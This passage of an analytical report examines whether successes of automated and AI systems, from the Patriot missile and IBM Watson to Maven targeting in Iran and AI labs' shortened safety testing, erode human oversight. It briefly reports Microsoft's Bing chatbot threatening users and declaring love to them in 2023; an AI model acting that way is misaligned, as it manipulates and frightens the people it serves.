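Whether giving up such approvals weakens institutional caution depends on what replaces them. Amazon says it prohibits certain destructive actions outright, limits what each agent can do, and holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for the results. Its cloud division, AWS, publishes a scale from human approval of every action to full autonomy, which companies can use to decide how strict their other controls should be. Uber, by contrast, removed its second operator and replaced that person with very little. Amazon is under production pressure too. Brandwine told his interviewer that the company was weighing the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind".

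Amazon has also added human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it lost orders and revenue after an incident involving advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It then required senior engineers to do extra reviews of changes made with AI. This is consistent with Brandwine's view, because examining one important change is closer to judging a plan than to approving dozens of commands in an afternoon. The case does suggest that Amazon brought people back because of a costly failure.

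The only figures for companies in general come from a survey of 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain by JumpCloud, which sells software for controlling what people and AI agents can access. According to *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?*, 25% of the leaders' organizations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% about six months earlier. The share that let agents take such actions without any human review rose from 11% to 26%.

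The 15-point fall is too large to be sampling error, but the two surveys differed in wording, answer options and mix of respondents. The second covered only organizations that mainly use Google's office software. JumpCloud calls the trends "directional", but its press release, *New Study* (2026), announced that most organizations had abandoned human oversight of AI. Even in the earlier survey, 60% did not require human review in advance. In the later one, the most common arrangement was automated review after the fact, at 44%.

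If the decline is real, success may not have caused it. Over the same period, the share of IT leaders who called their organizations mature in their use of AI fell from 40% to 23%, and the share reporting major gains in productivity fell from 50% to 41%. If good results were making organizations more confident, both figures should have risen. However, 35% of the organizations that JumpCloud rates as most advanced allow high-risk actions without human review, compared with 21% of the least advanced, which does suggest that success plays a part. But the rating gives credit for using agents in critical work, so it partly measures willingness to take that risk.

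## How a success in one setting leads to use in another

The people who decide where else to use an AI system may know only that it succeeded, unlike a reviewer, who works with it every day even after they stop checking it. Every success happens under particular conditions, such as a kind of task, a type of opponent or a length of time, and people tend to leave these out when they describe the success. The system is then known only as generally successful, and institutions can give it a bigger budget and permission to do more because of that reputation. They then use it under conditions that were not part of the original success.

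An AI system's error rate can rise sharply in a new setting, even if nobody has changed the system. Suppose a system handles 99% of routine cases correctly but only 60% of unusual ones. In a demonstration where 5% of cases are unusual, it gets about 3% of all cases wrong. If a buyer then uses it where 40% of cases are unusual, it gets nearly 17% wrong.

### The Patriot's borrowed automatic mode

An engineer at a contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the firing rules for the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, in skies that may be full of aircraft from both sides, so it is much more likely to confuse one kind of object with another.

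Hawley worked on studies of the system before it entered service in 1984. The studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules couldn't handle ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the mode, but kept it for possible Cold War emergencies.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for Patriot crews to work through each engagement step by step, so they switched the system to automatic. On 15 February, President Bush told workers at Raytheon, which built the Patriot, that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. He also mocked critics who had doubted that results from the test range would hold up in battle (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

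Ten days later, a Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the area never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traces the failure to a rounding error in the system's clock. The error was only about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth of a second, but it accumulated until someone restarted the computer. The longer the system ran, the further its radar searched from the incoming missile's actual position.

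| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Radar looks off target by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 metres |

The Patriot's designers expected it to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in one place. In Dhahran it had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army office in charge of the system could have noticed the danger, because two weeks earlier it had received Israeli data showing that the radar's search area shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, when the system could no longer track a Scud. Army officials wrote a correction but didn't calculate this limit, because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. They warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system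 would have taken about 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### How many Scuds it hit

According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, official estimates of the share of Scuds the Patriot destroyed fell from 100% during the war to 96%, then 80%, then 70% afterward. By 1992, the Army claimed at most 52% and had high confidence in only 25%. The committee thought there was a strong case for only 9% and concluded that the Patriot was "not the spectacular success" the public had been led to believe it was.

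GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) divides the Army's 25% into 9% with strong evidence, such as a Scud with Patriot fragments in it, and 16% with weaker evidence. It also warns that nobody had collected the data needed to settle the question. The physicist Theodore Postol saw Patriots miss by hundreds of metres on video, but other experts told the committee that ordinary video is too slow to show whether an interceptor hit.

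The early claims are understandable, because the Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the target's predicted position, even if the explosion was up to six times too far away to be effective. Crews and television viewers saw an explosion in the sky either way. Gordon Mitchell (2000), in *Placebo Defense*, instead accuses Pentagon officials of deliberately protecting a fiction.

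The Patriot's reputation, accurate or not, helped to attract funding for missile defence. Hildreth (1992) wrote in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* that it helped to justify budget requests for improving the Patriot, more money for the Strategic Defense Initiative, and plans for a limited defence of the United States against long-range missiles. The defence analyst John Pike told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Strategic Defense Initiative had been "going down the tubes" a year earlier. The Pentagon spent about $3 billion on the Patriot between the two Iraq wars, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

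The debate in 1992 was mostly about whether the Patriot could hit Scuds. Few people asked how often it would shoot at the wrong thing, although there was evidence about that too. The House committee found that crews had fired at least 45% of their 158 interceptors at debris or false targets. Hildreth listed automatic launches against false targets among the questions the Army's assessment had not addressed. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode had nearly shot down friendly aircraft.

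In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automation in air defence and urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but he "got nowhere". The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### Two aircraft in 2003

Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer in a Patriot missile battery misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

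The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

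Some units then put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had double-checked. This improvised safeguard failed about ten days later, when radar interference created a false missile track and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor detected and hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. Brookings cites a different account, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without independently checking it.

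The amount of friendly air traffic had changed most. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. US crews shot down two friendly aircraft, which is one per 20,500 flights but 18% of their 11 engagements. The mode was dangerous under these conditions, though it made sense for the war the planners expected, with more missiles and fewer friendly flights. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles while the coalition made 4,100 flights, then at the same error rate per flight, the Patriots would have been expected to shoot down 0.2 friendly aircraft while engaging all the missiles.

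Air commanders could have noticed this within days, since they scheduled the flights and knew that no Iraqi aircraft were in the air. The identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### Did the fame of 1991 matter?

Hawley's explanation is that the Army left the Gulf War "very full of itself", and that "self-congratulation led to complacency". He worked on the system for more than 35 years and knows it as well as almost anyone. But the Army ignored his warnings, and the shootings vindicated him. He published this account 25 years after he gave those warnings.

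The Defense Science Board's public summary blames the identification equipment, poor links between air defence systems, and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks. It doesn't mention complacency after 1991. It calls the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success", because crews engaged all nine missiles and almost certainly stopped at least eight.

Hawley, the board and the British investigators all say that the Army trained crews to trust the system, but only Hawley traces that trust to the Gulf War. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he quotes an Army inquiry that criticized a "blind faith in technology". This supports him, but that faith could have come from the sales pitch or the Cold War plans as easily as from the Gulf War. An Army document from the 1990s that cited the Gulf War record as a reason to shorten training would be much better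 evidence.

After the shootings, the Army added a setting that requires an operator's consent before the system fires, and its manual now lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode. Hawley complained in 2017 that training was still too short.

### From a quiz show to cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat the best human players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021), IBM ran an advertisement the next day saying it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. But Watson's lead scientist was warning colleagues to be careful about what they promised.

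A quiz question has one short, accepted answer, and IBM could train Watson on thousands of old questions with known answers. Watson could also skip a question when its confidence was low. But a cancer patient needs treatment even if the computer's confidence is low, good doctors may disagree about which treatment to give, and it can take years to find out who was right. Medical records are also harder to read than quiz questions. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, reported that Watson struggled with medical text, and quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said that AI systems of the time missed ambiguity and subtle clues that a doctor would notice.

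The quiz itself had included a warning. When a question asked for a US city, Watson answered "Toronto".

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to build an adviser for treating leukaemia and later lung cancer. In an October 2013 press release, quoted in Selanikio's *The Shaming of Watson*, the hospital said Watson had "been shown to be a powerful tool" for extracting insights from complex data. The hospital had spent $62.1 million by the time it shelved the project. According to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017), university auditors found that the hospital had sidestepped procurement rules. They also found that the project never went through the hospital's normal approval process for information technology, according to a passage of the audit in Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*. The people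 who ran that process were well placed to ask whether anyone had tested Watson on patient records.

IBM sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which it had developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. In 2018, the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM slides that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. The slides largely attributed these to training on a small number of invented cases, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. IBM disputed the report and told Fortune (2018) that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. Memorial Sloan Kettering told the Advisory Board (2018) that it believed the bad recommendations came up in testing and never reached real patients.

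A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that Watson's cancer product was useless for most cases and that "we bought it for marketing", Healthcare Dive reported. This is unusually direct evidence that reputation can sell a system. The hospital wanted the Watson name and hoped the product would become medically useful. By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M. In 2022, IBM announced the sale of Watson Health's data business.

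### Google's flu estimates

Google Flu Trends ended up in a new setting while doing the same job, because people's searches and Google's own search engine changed. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate flu levels from what people searched for. In a 2009 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported that their estimates closely matched those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and were available a week or two sooner. The press treated this as a triumph for big data.

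*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, examines what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. The developers had searched 50 million terms for the ones that best fitted 1,152 data points. If even one irrelevant term in a million fits such data by chance, a search of that size will find 50. Some terms, such as those about high school basketball, fitted well only because they peaked in winter. The developers removed these, but the model still partly detected winter rather than flu, and it largely missed the swine flu outbreak that began in the spring of 2009.

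Google revised the model, which then erred in the other direction. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's engineers had contributed to the overestimates by adding features that suggested related searches, so that someone who searched for "cough" might then search for flu. News coverage of flu may also have led healthy people to search for it.

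Google could have caught the errors by comparing each estimate with the official figure that came out about two weeks later. One week's error helped predict the next. Lazer and colleagues found that simple projections from the CDC's older figures were more accurate than Google's estimates, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone.

The consequences were mild, mainly because the CDC kept collecting reports from doctors despite Google's success. This method was slower, but it let people measure the errors in Google's flu estimates. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

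### Klarna's customer service

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a recent example, although its retreat was only partial. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that the typical time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two. The figures became a standard example of AI replacing office work.

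In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept its AI assistant for most enquiries.

The first month's figures for speed and satisfaction were averages across all the assistant's conversations, many of which were presumably simple questions about refunds and payments. Those averages are weak evidence of how well the assistant handled a disputed debt or a fraud. The agents who took over the difficult conversations would have been the first to notice if it handled them badly.

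The success probably did not cause the cuts. Siemiatkowski said in December 2024 that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier, before it had the assistant's first-month results. The company was also under pressure to cut costs before selling shares to the public. The success probably made an existing plan easier to defend.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Wider use of a system is responsible only for harm that would not have occurred without it. By that standard, wider use of the Patriot explains little of the death toll at Dhahran. If working Patriots destroyed between 9% and 25% of the Scuds they engaged, a battery with a perfect clock would probably have failed to stop the Scud that hit Dhahran too. The Army would also have put the battery there without the Patriot's fame, because it had nothing better to use against Scuds.

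The effect of complacency on the 2003 shootings is harder to judge. Even if the Army had judged Patriot's 1991 performance accurately, it would have needed automatic firing against ballistic missiles, and it would still have had faulty identification equipment, missing radios and crowded skies. The most plausible difference is better training. A crew with more practice at recognizing false alarms might have waited, which would probably have prevented the Tornado shooting. So if Hawley is right about why the training was poor, complacency may have led to deaths.

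Watson is the clearest case of harm from extending a success to a new setting, though the harm was mostly lost money and time. If Watson had not just won Jeopardy!, MD Anderson probably would not have paid so much for an untested cancer adviser. But without Watson, the hospital might have spent the money on another AI project and wasted it anyway, because its financial controls were weak.

### A success that did carry over

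Some spectacular successes do transfer to new settings. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program did far better than its rivals in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. The organizers used proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so entrants couldn't have seen the answers. Biologists then used AlphaFold for the same task, and by 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which researchers around the world now rely on.

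The contest AlphaFold entered resembled its later use much more closely than a quiz show resembles work in a cancer clinic. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, so biologists know which predictions to check in the laboratory. DeepMind's partners warned users that nobody had validated the program for predicting the effects of mutations, which they might otherwise have tried because of its reputation.

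Waymo, by contrast, opened its service in a few cities at a time and collected new evidence in each. Its record in Phoenix was a good reason to try San Francisco, but the company still had to find out how its cars would handle the hills and fog.

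## The US military's use of AI after operations in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began an air war on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, within a day. News organizations reported that AI played a part in both operations, so the US military is a recent test case for whether success erodes caution. The timing of each policy change matters, because the Pentagon was already cutting some of its safety checks and buying more AI before either operation.

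### What AI did in the two operations

There is little evidence about AI's role in the Venezuela operation. American media reported that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the operation against Maduro. Experts interviewed by Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield* disagreed about how significant this was. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought Claude had done "more mundane tasks", such as collecting or analysing satellite images. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubted that such error-prone models could succeed in any military setting. Neither view implies that the raid would have failed without AI.

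The evidence about Iran is better because officials have spoken on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. On 11 March, he said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" were helping his forces sift through data in seconds (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map, helps identify targets, and suggests which unit and weapon should hit each one. An officer can then order the strike from the same screen.

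Claude's role within Maven is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that makes Maven easier to use, and The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. The Defense One and New York Times account seems more likely, since Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before Palantir added Claude.

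The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces struck more than 1,000 on the first day, ten times what they could have managed before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people split 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each would have about 14 minutes to check each target. CENTCOM may well have had more people, and it had prepared many of its targets long before, but a smaller staff means fewer people who might notice a mistake.

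More strikes also mean more chances for a rare mistake. Suppose one in 10,000 targets involves a disastrous error that gets past every check. A campaign against 1,300 targets has about a 12% chance of at least one disaster, and a campaign against 13,000 has about a 73% chance. Maven would have to make such errors ten times rarer to keep the larger campaign's risk at about 12%.

Classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next during the war, and unclassified use by 38%, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. At one point, users consumed about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) a day. Palantir says the number of Maven users had doubled every six months for more than two years, or about 12% a month, so ordinary growth can't explain the jump in classified use. But people use a war-planning system more during a war whether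 or not it is going well. Usage figures from the months after the 38 days would be better evidence of the effect of success.

The war's success is also disputed. Cooper said US forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. An Air Force general credited AI with getting threat warnings to pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. An early count of targets can still raise confidence in a system, as the Patriot's supposed hits did in 1991.

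### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths, while a UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The school was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, but US databases still listed it as a military site. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected.

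The first accounts largely cleared AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts. Fixed sites like the Minab base usually come from target lists compiled by analysts over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

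In September, Bloomberg published a less favourable account from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that they described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. According to a more detailed summary of Bloomberg's findings in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at CENTCOM expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

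These accounts are compatible. People had failed to update the database years before the war, so the mistake did not start with AI. But if staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence, a check it did not perform, that would be a case of automation bias. It's hard to say how much any such reliance mattered, because a slower review using the same database might also have approved the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

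Success in Iran can't explain the Minab strike, which happened on the first day of the operation. If CENTCOM's staff trusted Maven too much, that trust came from earlier experience, such as exercises, the raid on Venezuela, or the strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, where the military had used Maven's software to find targets.

That experience gave little reason to trust Maven to protect civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of the technology in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. According to the Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Both findings concern older versions of Maven, and recognizing an object in an image is a different task from noticing that a database is out of date.

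### Cuts that came before the operations

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026) says the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" both its testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm. The timing of these cuts and of later changes limits which of them the two operations could have caused.

| Date | Change | Which operation could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | Pentagon halves its weapons-testing office | Neither |
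| 2025, or February 2026 in one account | Pentagon cuts most civilian-harm staff | Neither, or Venezuela on the later date |
| 12 January 2026 | Pentagon announces "AI-first" strategy | Venezuela, in only nine days |
| 27 February | Pentagon breaks with Anthropic over limits on use | Venezuela |
| 9 March | Pentagon makes Maven a long-term programme | Either |
| June | Trump tells the military to adopt AI faster | Either |
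| Early July | One manager takes charge of unmanned systems | Either |
| September | Officials describe new uses of Maven | Either |
| 30 September | Hegseth proposes Autonomous Warfare Command | Either |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut to the weapons-testing office more than seven months before the raid on Venezuela, leaving it with 46 people, about half its previous staff. This was a large reduction in institutional caution, but neither operation can have caused it.

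In 2022, the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. Accounts differ on when the cuts to this work happened. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. The Air Force Times, citing Politico, dates the staff cuts to February 2026. These cuts removed about 90% of the staff at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre and reduced CENTCOM's team from ten people to one.

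The two dates may refer to different stages of the same cuts. Either way, the Pentagon made the cuts before Minab, and Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the school site. If the later date is right, the success in Venezuela could have influenced the cuts, but Hegseth's emphasis on lethality is a simpler explanation.

The Pentagon announced its "AI-first" strategy nine days after Maduro's capture, but it could hardly have developed the strategy in that time. Hegseth had already told the Army to put AI into its command systems by 2027, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had hired four AI companies, including Anthropic, to build trial versions of AI agents. The administration justified rapid adoption mainly by the need to compete with China, which suggests that competition explains the strategy better than the raid's success does. The raid may have made the strategy easier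 to promote.

The break with Anthropic is the best evidence that the Venezuelan success weakened a limit on the military's use of AI. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When they renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its rival OpenAI within hours. Toh and Ayoub write that Claude's reported use in Venezuela led to the standoff. But the Pentagon could have wanted fewer restrictions even without that success, and the limits it opposed were Anthropic's. The Pentagon's own policy still required people to select all targets.

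### Wider use after the operations

On 9 March, ten days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a long-term programme with its own budget line. He also moved responsibility for it to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon's next budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Feinberg said the change was meant to maintain a "data-driven decision advantage", and the passages of his memo that CSIS quotes do not cite results from Venezuela or Iran. Maven had already been growing quickly for years and had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. On Palantir's figures, it would have had about 80,000 a year later even without a spectacular success.

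In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth then created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The article's title uses the phrase "new oversight" for this change, but putting one person in charge of a programme is different from giving someone the power to check and stop its systems. The change could improve safety if the manager insists on testing, or weaken it if the manager prioritises speed.

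By September, the military was extending Maven to logistics, troop readiness, supply chains and budgets. This was partly a response to a problem in the war, which showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around its supply of munitions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. CENTCOM has also reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen, where the enemy and the available intelligence may differ from those in Iran.

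On 30 September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Creating it requires action by Congress, and planners want it to begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to a 30 November memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated French armour at Agincourt in 1415. His argument that cheap weapons can beat expensive ones doesn't depend on Maven having worked well in Iran.

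### Fears about weaker checks

Of the three predicted outcomes, only wider use is clearly documented after the operations, and success was probably only one of several causes. The evidence that success led to relaxed oversight is much weaker. In March, Verdi warned that the United States might want to drop more guardrails, including human oversight, because the operations in Venezuela and Iran seemed so effective. His forecast expresses this report's central claim, and he made it before most of the later changes.

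Some of those changes point towards looser checks. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks as bottlenecks. His office was trying out AI to speed them up. It was also looking to save time at every stage from the first call for proposals to final permission to run the software, a process that could take 18 months. Faster approvals could be just as careful, since much of the wait may be paperwork. To show that success had weakened the approval process, we would need to know which tests the Pentagon had dropped and whether it cited the war as a reason.

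Stanley argues that delay is also dangerous and that "the way we've always done it" is the riskiest option. What happened at Minab partly supports him, because better software might have caught an error that people had missed for years. Stanley says his office tests its algorithms diligently and that people and machines should check each other's work. If each misses 10% of bad targets and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. But if both rely on the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same targets, and the second check will add very little. Stanley's office is responsible for expanding Maven, so its tests are a poor substitute for those of the independent testing office that Hegseth cut.

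Critics doubt that the human half of Stanley's team has enough time to do its job. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The research on approval fatigue makes this a reasonable worry. But the same worry would apply to any fast targeting system, even one without a famous success, and it doesn't show that reviewers became less careful after the operations in Venezuela or Iran.

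The clearest change in targeting since the war is that oversight has tightened. After Minab, CENTCOM strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. CENTCOM, the Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the military's main databases, so people have to fix the errors it finds. A visible disaster seems to have made CENTCOM more careful, and it responded partly by using more AI.

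The Pentagon has not restored its lost staff in the same way. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team still had one member. Software may be better than tired analysts at comparing thousands of satellite images, but somebody also has to investigate what a strike hit. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster.

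The hardest fear to test is that success has led the Pentagon to give less weight to rare disasters. When Stanley spoke about the Iran campaign, he said his biggest fear was that computing capacity would not keep up with demand, but he also said he was very worried about mistakes in war. Budget and staffing decisions are more revealing. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and its companion system while fewer than 20 people across the department worked on civilian harm. It also has no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). These are signs that the Pentagon gives rare disasters too little weight, but it cut the staff before the first strike on Iran, so success there can't explain the cuts.

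## What AI developers did after their own successes and incidents

The companies that supply the Pentagon with AI have also had spectacular successes. They decide for themselves how long to test a model, who may use it and when to stop training it, so they can become more or less cautious much faster than an army can.

### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and tens of millions of people tried it within weeks. Google had built a comparable system but kept it from the public, partly to protect its reputation. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and wanted quicker approvals from the employees who reviewed products for fairness. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the next month.

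Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot made threats and declared its love. Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, then started raising the limit within a week.

ChatGPT was OpenAI's success, but caution loosened most clearly at Google. OpenAI gave testers six months with its next major model, GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the testing must have begun before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI apparently did not cut it short after ChatGPT's sudden fame. One company's success can evidently erode caution at another through competition.

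### From six months of testing to a few days

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week. One of them said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI ran some tests on intermediate versions of a model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said those versions were nearly identical to the ones it released.

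Automation could make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that expert testers would take 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would find it about 95% of the time in six months of testing, but only about 11% of the time in one week. Automated tests would have to search about 26 times as fast to match the six-month result in a week. That is easy when the test runs thousands of known prompts, but much harder when testers are looking for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

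City AM attributes the cut in testing time to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's own record of releases without a catastrophe may have made shorter tests easier to accept, but neither the company nor its critics gave that as the reason.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had noticed a related change a month earlier. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, and released the model in stages. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about GPT-2 in the company's new post on its approach to safety. He thought the post favoured releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. NASA's managers shifted the burden of proof in the same direction on the night before Challenger's launch. GPT-2 did no great harm, but that may be because it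 was harmless or because OpenAI was careful. A company that assumes the model was harmless will conclude that its caution was unnecessary.

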